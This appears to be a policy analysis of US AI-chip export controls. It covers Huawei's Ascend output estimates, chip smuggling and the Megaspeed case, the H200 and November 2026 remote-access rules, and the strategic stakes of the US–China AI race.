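Estimates of Huawei's Ascend output in 2025 differ by a factor of four. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June that Huawei could make just 200,000 Ascends that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* reports that people familiar with Huawei's plans told Bloomberg the company would make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI estimate much higher totals.

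| Estimate | Ascends in 2025 | Ascends in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kessler, in Bloomberg Law | 200,000 | None given |
| Bloomberg's sources, in IEEE ComSoc | About 300,000 (910C only) | About 600,000 (910C only) |
| McGuire, median case | 400,000 | 1 million |
| McGuire, high case | 800,000 | 2 million |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | Under 1 million without more foreign HBM |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

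Shipment data support the higher estimates. The market research firm IDC found that Huawei shipped more than 300,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2025 and 572,000 in the first half of 2026, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026). Huawei had passed Kessler's figure for all of 2025 by June of that year. Kessler could still have been right about how many chips China could make without TSMC's dies.

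The 2025 total is weak evidence of how many dies SMIC made, because Huawei could have relied on dies from TSMC. Patel and colleagues count 507,000 Ascends shipped in 2024, mostly single-die 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were two-die 910Cs. Together these contain about 2 million dies. If a quarter of the chips failed in packaging, Huawei would have needed roughly 2.6 million dies, fewer than the 2.9 million TSMC had supplied.

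McGuire raises the possibility that SMIC made few or none of the 910B and 910C dies. Patel and colleagues think it made plenty in 2025, but Huawei didn't have enough HBM to turn them all into finished chips. Outsiders can't easily tell which is right, because shipment data doesn't include dies in storage.

The year 2026 is a better test, because Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC dies to run out by about the middle of the year. They also predicted that Huawei would make fewer Ascends than in 2025, because the foreign memory would be gone and the Chinese manufacturer CXMT would produce only about 2 million stacks of HBM. That is enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs.

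Output rose instead, because Huawei found ways around the shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI estimates that half of the 1.5 million Ascends made in 2026 are 950PRs, which probably use cheaper, slower memory. Of the rest, 430,000 are 910Cs with stockpiled or smuggled HBM, 80,000 are 950DTs with smuggled HBM, and only 240,000 are 950DTs with Chinese HBM.

Patel and colleagues were wrong about the number of chips but largely right about the bottleneck. The 950PR has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C. Huawei designed it for processing the user's prompt, the first stage of inference, which depends less on memory bandwidth than generating the answer does.

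Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will have made 2.3 million Ascend chips in 2025 and 2026. That would make Allen right about both the "millions" and the timing, though he didn't foresee the kind of chip that makes up a third of the total. Continued growth in chips with fast memory depends on CXMT, which SemiAnalysis expects to raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 in 2028.

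### How much computing power that is

An Ascend has much less processing power than a current Nvidia chip, so chip counts overstate Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's. Epoch AI converts both companies' output into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same processing power on paper. Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 equal 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia's 5.9 million equal 23 million. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, with less than 4 percent as much total computing power.

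McGuire had reached similar results. In his high case, Huawei produces about 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. In his median case, the share starts under 3 percent and falls to 1 percent. He meant the high case to be generous, but its figure of 800,000 chips for 2025 matches the later estimates, so it is the better guide to that year. McGuire argues for keeping the export controls, and low estimates for Huawei support his argument, but Epoch AI's separate model produces similar results.

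DeepSeek reportedly found that a 910C delivers about 60 percent of an H100's performance in inference. At that rate, even Allen's upper limit of 3.6 million 910Cs would equal about 2.2 million H100s, less than a tenth of Nvidia's estimated output for 2026.

The performance gap between individual Huawei and Nvidia chips is also growing. Huawei plans to double performance with each of its next two generations, the Ascend 960 in late 2027 and the 970 in late 2028. But Nvidia is improving faster, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead per chip to grow from about 7 times in 2026 to 17.5 times in 2027.

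In September 2026 Huawei's Xu Zhijun said that Ascends were outselling Nvidia's chips in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). But in the first half of the year Nvidia had 34 percent of the market and Huawei 28 percent, according to IDC figures reported in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Nvidia's shipments had fallen 44 percent in a year, to 678,000, so Huawei may have overtaken it since June.

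Either way, sales in China are a poor measure of whether Huawei can compete, because American rules keep many of Nvidia's best chips out of that market. Li (2026) similarly reports in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* that Chinese companies now supply most of the country's AI chips, but developers still prefer Nvidia for training the most advanced models.

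### Software and clusters

Allen expected customers to have trouble using Ascends even when they could get them. DeepSeek had judged the chips unattractive for training, and industry sources told Allen that the company thought Ascends and CANN were years away from being a workable alternative to Nvidia and CUDA. The *Financial Times* had reported that even Huawei staff found CANN "difficult and unstable to use". Allen cites Google as a precedent, since it needed two to three years to get real benefits from moving its AI work from Nvidia's chips to its own.

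According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its planned R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Patel and colleagues say the attempt delayed the model.

Huawei is trying to make the move easier. It has released much of CANN as open-source software, and the 950 can run programs in the same basic style as Nvidia's chips, which earlier Ascends could not. Allen thought that DeepSeek and the programmers who follow it might do the most to improve CANN. Epoch AI also thinks Chinese labs could improve it, since those short of chips have a strong incentive to find and fix its faults, but it still considers CANN years behind CUDA.

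Huawei has made more progress in connecting chips. Allen wrote that the company had a "credible path" to a cluster of a million Ascends but would struggle to make them work together. Its CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 Ascends. The House Select Committee on China (2025) quotes a press report that White House officials found the system performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72, which has 72 chips. If so, Huawei can match an Nvidia system with more than five times as many chips, but doing so quickly uses up its limited supply.

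Huawei's next system is supposed to connect 8,192 chips, and in 2026 the company announced a design for making a million processors work as one computer. Epoch AI notes that Huawei hasn't published the measurements needed to judge how well chips in its largest systems communicate.

### Manufacturing without EUV

Allen expected that SMIC, without EUV machines, would remain at 7 nm, "or perhaps a flawed 5 nm", for many years. He also took seriously Huawei's attempt to develop its own EUV machines. Huawei was investing $1.66 billion in a Shanghai research center for chipmaking tools, and it had another center in Shenzhen where, according to a local investor, thousands of people were working on lithography.

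The forecast has held so far. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to produce its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors per square millimeter, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its newest chips.

Huawei hopes to get around this by stacking two layers of circuits, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Yield is again a problem, because both layers have to work. Epoch AI calculates that if 70 percent of Kirin phone dies are good, about half of two-layer Kirin stacks will be too, before any losses in joining them. For large AI dies of 800 square millimeters with the same defect density, only about 1 percent of two-layer stacks would be good. Huawei is therefore starting with phones and doesn't plan to use the technique in an Ascend until 2030.

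## What Allen recommends, and what governments did

Allen never lists his recommendations, but the judgments in his report contain or imply at least five:

- Congress should give BIS more money, skilled staff, enforcement agents and better tools for analyzing data.
- Intelligence agencies should help enforce the controls, as declassified CIA documents show they did in the Cold War.
- Washington should keep its allies willing to cooperate.
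- TSMC should have no doubt that supplying Huawei again would cost it far more than it could earn.
- Officials should stop giving China months of warning before a rule takes effect.

Allen supports his request for BIS funding with figures. In March 2025 the bureau had fewer than 600 employees and just under $200 million a year to police exports of hundreds of kinds of technology to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Allen cites reporting by *The Information* on eight chip-smuggling networks, each with more than $100 million in sales to China. Their combined sales were at least four times the bureau's annual budget. A month before Allen's report came out, the Attorney General disbanded the Justice Department unit that prosecuted companies for breaking export controls, without explaining who would take over its work.

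Allen thinks the worst choice is to "regulate aggressively but with large loopholes and weak enforcement," which he says describes the first Trump administration's policy and much of Biden's. Many of the drawbacks begin when Washington announces a rule, because China then has a reason to stockpile and to replace American products, but the rule helps only if it keeps chips and tools out of China.

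Allen overstates the point when he says such a policy brings nearly all the costs and none of the benefits, because he also argues that the leaky controls slowed DeepSeek. The costs were also smaller than he implies, since the H800 loophole let Nvidia keep earning billions in China.

### Legal sales of the H20 and H200

Within weeks, the dispute in Washington had moved to how good a chip Nvidia may legally sell to China, a question the report barely discusses. The Trump administration blocked the H20, Nvidia's weaker chip for the Chinese market, in April 2025 and allowed it again in July. According to Phenomenal World (2025), no major technology company had dared in March to suggest giving China access to leading American AI hardware. More than 20 security experts and former officials urged the administration to change its mind.

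Allen agreed with them on a CSIS podcast that August. Export Compliance Daily's *Export Controls Have Helped Nvidia Stay Ahead of Chinese, Researcher Says* quotes him as saying that "all the best Chinese AI companies" thought the H20 would help them. He also noted that the White House promised tougher export controls in its AI Action Plan just as the administration was loosening them.

In December 2025 Trump approved sales to China of the H200, a much stronger chip, and BIS set the terms a month later in a revised licensing policy. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, explains them. For each chip model, a company may ship China at most half as many units as it has sold for use in the United States. It must certify that Chinese orders won't delay American ones. Each chip also passes through a testing laboratory in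 the United States, which lets the government collect a 25 percent import tariff.

CNAS estimates that Nvidia had sold about 1.7 million H200s for use in the United States, so the cap would let China buy up to 850,000. A similar chip from AMD brings the total to nearly 900,000 H200-equivalents. CNAS calls this more than twice what Chinese factories would make in 2026, but it assumed they would make only 390,000. Epoch AI later estimated Huawei's 2026 output alone at 880,000 H100-equivalents. The H200 has the same processing power as the H100, so on that estimate the cap equals about a year of Huawei's production.

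CNAS considers the safeguards almost unenforceable. A buyer in China can pass chips on to others, and the rule relies on companies such as Alibaba to report their customers, even though Chinese law requires these companies to help the security services. TSMC's chief executive had said that advanced capacity was "about three times short" of demand, so sellers would struggle to promise that Chinese orders would not delay other customers' orders.

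Beijing also resisted the sales. Chinese customs officers reportedly told agents that H200s could not enter the country, and the government told technology companies to buy them only when necessary. Nvidia's total shipments in China shrank over the year to mid-2026, so any H200s that arrived did not make up for its other losses there.

### Smuggling and the Megaspeed case

Industry sources told Allen that large-scale smuggling of H100s was under way by early 2024. Some smugglers who expected an inspection copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China and stuck them on other machines. Allen also points out that customers with Singapore billing addresses accounted for 18 percent of Nvidia's revenue, while shipments to Singapore accounted for only 2 percent. The gap could reflect smuggling or multinational companies that pay their bills from a Singapore office.

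Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, is the case that has since drawn the most attention. McGuire recounts its history in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, partly from reporting by *The New York Times*. In October 2023 the Commerce Department barred AI chip sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. Three weeks later a newly formed Singapore company took over Megaspeed, and four days after that Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It ended the year with $5.7 million in cash, but it won Alibaba as its main customer, raised billions of dollars and spent them on AI chips. Suppliers shipped the chips without a license because Megaspeed was formally a Singaporean company.

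None of this proves smuggling, because a genuinely Singaporean company could at the time legally buy the chips and rent them to Alibaba over the internet. The shipments broke the rules only if Megaspeed was a Chinese company or if the chips themselves went on to China.

In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded that computers containing Nvidia chips had reached China illegally through "our customers' customers' customer" (*Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, The Korea Times, 2026). But he said Nvidia had no proof that Megaspeed had smuggled any, and that Nvidia had never knowingly diverted chips. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, after inspectors got the impression that Megaspeed didn't want them to look in some of its boxes. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny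 over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Nvidia has since introduced a system called Fleet Intelligence to help locate its chips.

The Justice Department is still investigating. On November 23 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, which is an administrative decision, not a verdict. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis by the China research firm Rhodium Group, repeats reports that Commerce paused its inquiry after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted BIS, then delayed the listing for months. Nobody has publicly established that this happened. Gioino (2026) reports in *Troubling and potentially telling* that a Republican senator has demanded the letters that would show what Commerce told Nvidia about Megaspeed.

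McGuire adds that Megaspeed reportedly kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers after June 2025. One possible supplier is Aivres, the American affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List. Companies could sell to Aivres without a license because the controls don't cover Chinese firms inside the United States.

The senators did not learn how many chips had been diverted. SemiAnalysis estimates in *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. An H100 uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so that would be equivalent to about a million H100s, more than Huawei's estimated output for 2026. If the estimate is roughly right, Allen's report gave smuggling too little space.

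Allen puts much of the blame for weak enforcement on BIS's lack of resources. But Commerce was already investigating Megaspeed, and if the reports of a pause are true, enforcement in this case lacked political backing, which a larger budget wouldn't have supplied.

### The November 2026 rule

Allen's two conditions for success cover smuggled chips and Chinese-made chips, but not the American chips that Chinese companies can rent in other countries. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by August 2026 a US agency was mapping this legal trade, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to it.

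The government acted on November 16. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) makes three main changes:

- **Remote access:** Exporters need a license to supply AI chips to overseas data centers that provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Recommendation systems for shops and social media are exempt.
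- **Higher-risk countries:** Exporters need a license to send AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter reports the shipment.
- **Foreign foundries:** A foundry must presume that an advanced chip is a restricted AI chip, and the rule leaves it fewer ways to show otherwise.

The foundry provision is closest to what Allen asked for. He had hoped the Foundry Rule of January 2025 would shut Huawei out of TSMC for good. But the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) postponed one of that rule's deadlines in April 2026, and McGuire says the government hadn't fully enforced its restrictions on shell companies.

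The new rule also threatens to blacklist foreign companies that help others evade the controls. The threat is credible against a small cloud company but much less so against TSMC, because the United States depends on TSMC for Nvidia's chips. Allen doesn't say what penalty would deter TSMC without hurting its American customers.

The rule took effect on November 19, three days after BIS filed it, so Chinese companies had far less notice of its final terms than they had of the memory ban. Allen also wanted the rest of the government to help the Commerce Department, but not in the way it was involved in this rule. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Rhodium Group calls this a "coup" against Commerce.

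The US government has relied more on pressure than persuasion with other countries. In the rule, it threatens import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion. Allen's example suggests that pressure can work. He thinks Singapore may have arrested three alleged smugglers partly because it feared a low rank in Biden's AI Diffusion Framework, which sorted countries into tiers for access to chips. The November rule formally scrapped that framework, which the government had never enforced.

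### Chipmaking tools and the bills in Congress

In December 2025 Allen told the Senate that the controls on advanced chipmaking equipment mattered most. He argued that these controls cost toolmakers little, because worldwide demand for chips determines how many machines the companies sell. If China can't buy an advanced machine, a factory in Taiwan, South Korea or the United States will need it instead. He quoted ASML's finance chief, who told investors that the company bases its forecasts on global demand for wafers and doesn't model China separately. This is reasonable over several years, though a finance chief reassuring investors has a motive to say it.

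Congress is close to tightening these controls. The MATCH Act would ban ASML from selling China any immersion DUV machine, the kind SMIC uses to make its 7 nm chips. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that on December 3 Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed, agreed to attach these and a third bill to the annual defense act. McGuire expects all three to pass by the end of the year, but as of December 5 none was law.

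The MATCH Act may repeat the mistake that Allen criticized most sharply by giving Chinese chipmakers time to order lithography machines before a ban. In July, congressional leaders moved to put the measures in the defense bill and Beijing publicly objected, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). Chipmakers have therefore had at least five months to place orders. A legislature can hardly avoid giving this warning because it debates its bills in public, but BIS could have acted faster.

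### The case for selling more

The innovation-policy scholar Charles Wessner argues that export controls can delay China but can't secure American leadership. Allen mostly agrees, since he expects the US to lead by a year or two at best. They differ mainly over how valuable a delay is.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF 2025) wants narrower controls. It supports keeping advanced chips out of Chinese military systems but thinks that blocking the H20, which cost Nvidia $5.5 billion, went too far. In its view, American sales alone are too small to pay for the next generation of chips, and controls push China to build its own. Nvidia's Jensen Huang similarly wants to keep China dependent on American computing power and argues that tighter controls would only speed up China's self-reliance.

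The revenue argument is weak while Nvidia can sell every chip TSMC makes for it. The dependence argument is harder to dismiss, and Allen answers it with a thought experiment. If the United States offered China unlimited nuclear submarines, he says, China would buy them, take them apart and keep funding its own shipyards. The United States would earn money from the sales, but its lead would still shrink.

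The comparison suits chipmaking tools better than chips. A buyer can learn a lot from taking apart a lithography machine, but Huawei already designs good chips and lacks a factory that can make them in quantity. Allen's own examples of Chinese espionage and reverse engineering are mostly about equipment.

China's behavior is better evidence for Allen's side. Before Washington restricted any Nvidia chips, Beijing had ordered government agencies and many state companies to remove all foreign technology within three years. When Washington offered the H200, Beijing discouraged companies from buying it. A government that turns down good chips during a shortage is unlikely to let itself become dependent on them. But Beijing gave its order after the US action against ZTE in 2018, so the order can't show how China would have behaved without any controls.

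### How much the choice is worth

Rhodium Group compares two scenarios. In the first, Trump bargains with Beijing and lets Chinese companies rent computing power from the large American cloud providers. In the second, the US government enforces its limits on remote access, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licenses. The table shows, for each scenario, how many times more computing power the United States would have than Chinese firms could use.

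| Path | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

The gap in 2030 is the same whether the US enforces its controls strictly and Huawei succeeds, or the US bargains and Huawei does not succeed. China's chip factories therefore matter about as much as the choice between enforcement and bargaining, which supports Allen's emphasis on chipmaking tools.

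The gaps look less dramatic when converted into time. At Epoch AI's early-2025 growth rates, a 17-fold gap equals about 13 months, a fivefold gap about seven months and a threefold gap about five. Strict enforcement would add five or six months to the American lead if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly, but only two or three if it grows quickly. If AI grew more slowly, each gap would represent more time. The gaps are between national totals, which don't measure how much computing power any one laboratory has.

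Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is a muddled policy between the two paths, because the White House fears Chinese retaliation and its advisers disagree. Such a policy would be close to the one Allen considers worst.

### Winning the race, or slowing it

Allen wants the United States to reach artificial general intelligence first, but he does not explain how a short lead would benefit it. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes a belief among strategic planners that the first country to get there will begin a "hundred-year dynasty", but that prediction also lacks an explanation of how this would happen.

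Rhodium describes how a short lead might grow through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Laboratories already use AI for parts of this work. If models could do all of it without people, and each generation arrived sooner than the last, a developer with a lead of a few months might pull away before anyone could catch up. If the process is gradual, that lead stays small and shrinks as methods leak. Huang expects it to be gradual, but Allen's goal makes sense mainly if it is fast.

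But racing is also most dangerous in the fast version. If rival developers expect the winner to take everything, each has a strong reason to cut its safety tests short. If the makers of the first system to reach that level can't control it, they gain little by having built it before China. An American government that openly seeks a permanent advantage also gives Beijing a reason to hurry.

Some supporters of strict export controls want the United States to keep its lead so that American developers have time to be careful. Rhodium describes Anthropic and others as holding that self-improving AI may be dangerous enough to need limits on how fast it is developed, and that the United States can safely slow down only if China does too.

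Gaining a strategic advantage over China and making time for safety testing call for the same controls, so supporters of the two aims can work together for now. But time spent on testing reduces the time left to gain an advantage. If the United States is seven months ahead and spends six months on testing, it has one month left. A lead over China also doesn't make any American company slow down, because each company's closest competitors are other American companies. Using the lead for safety would require Washington to restrain American laboratories as well as Chinese ones, and Allen's report proposes no way to do that.
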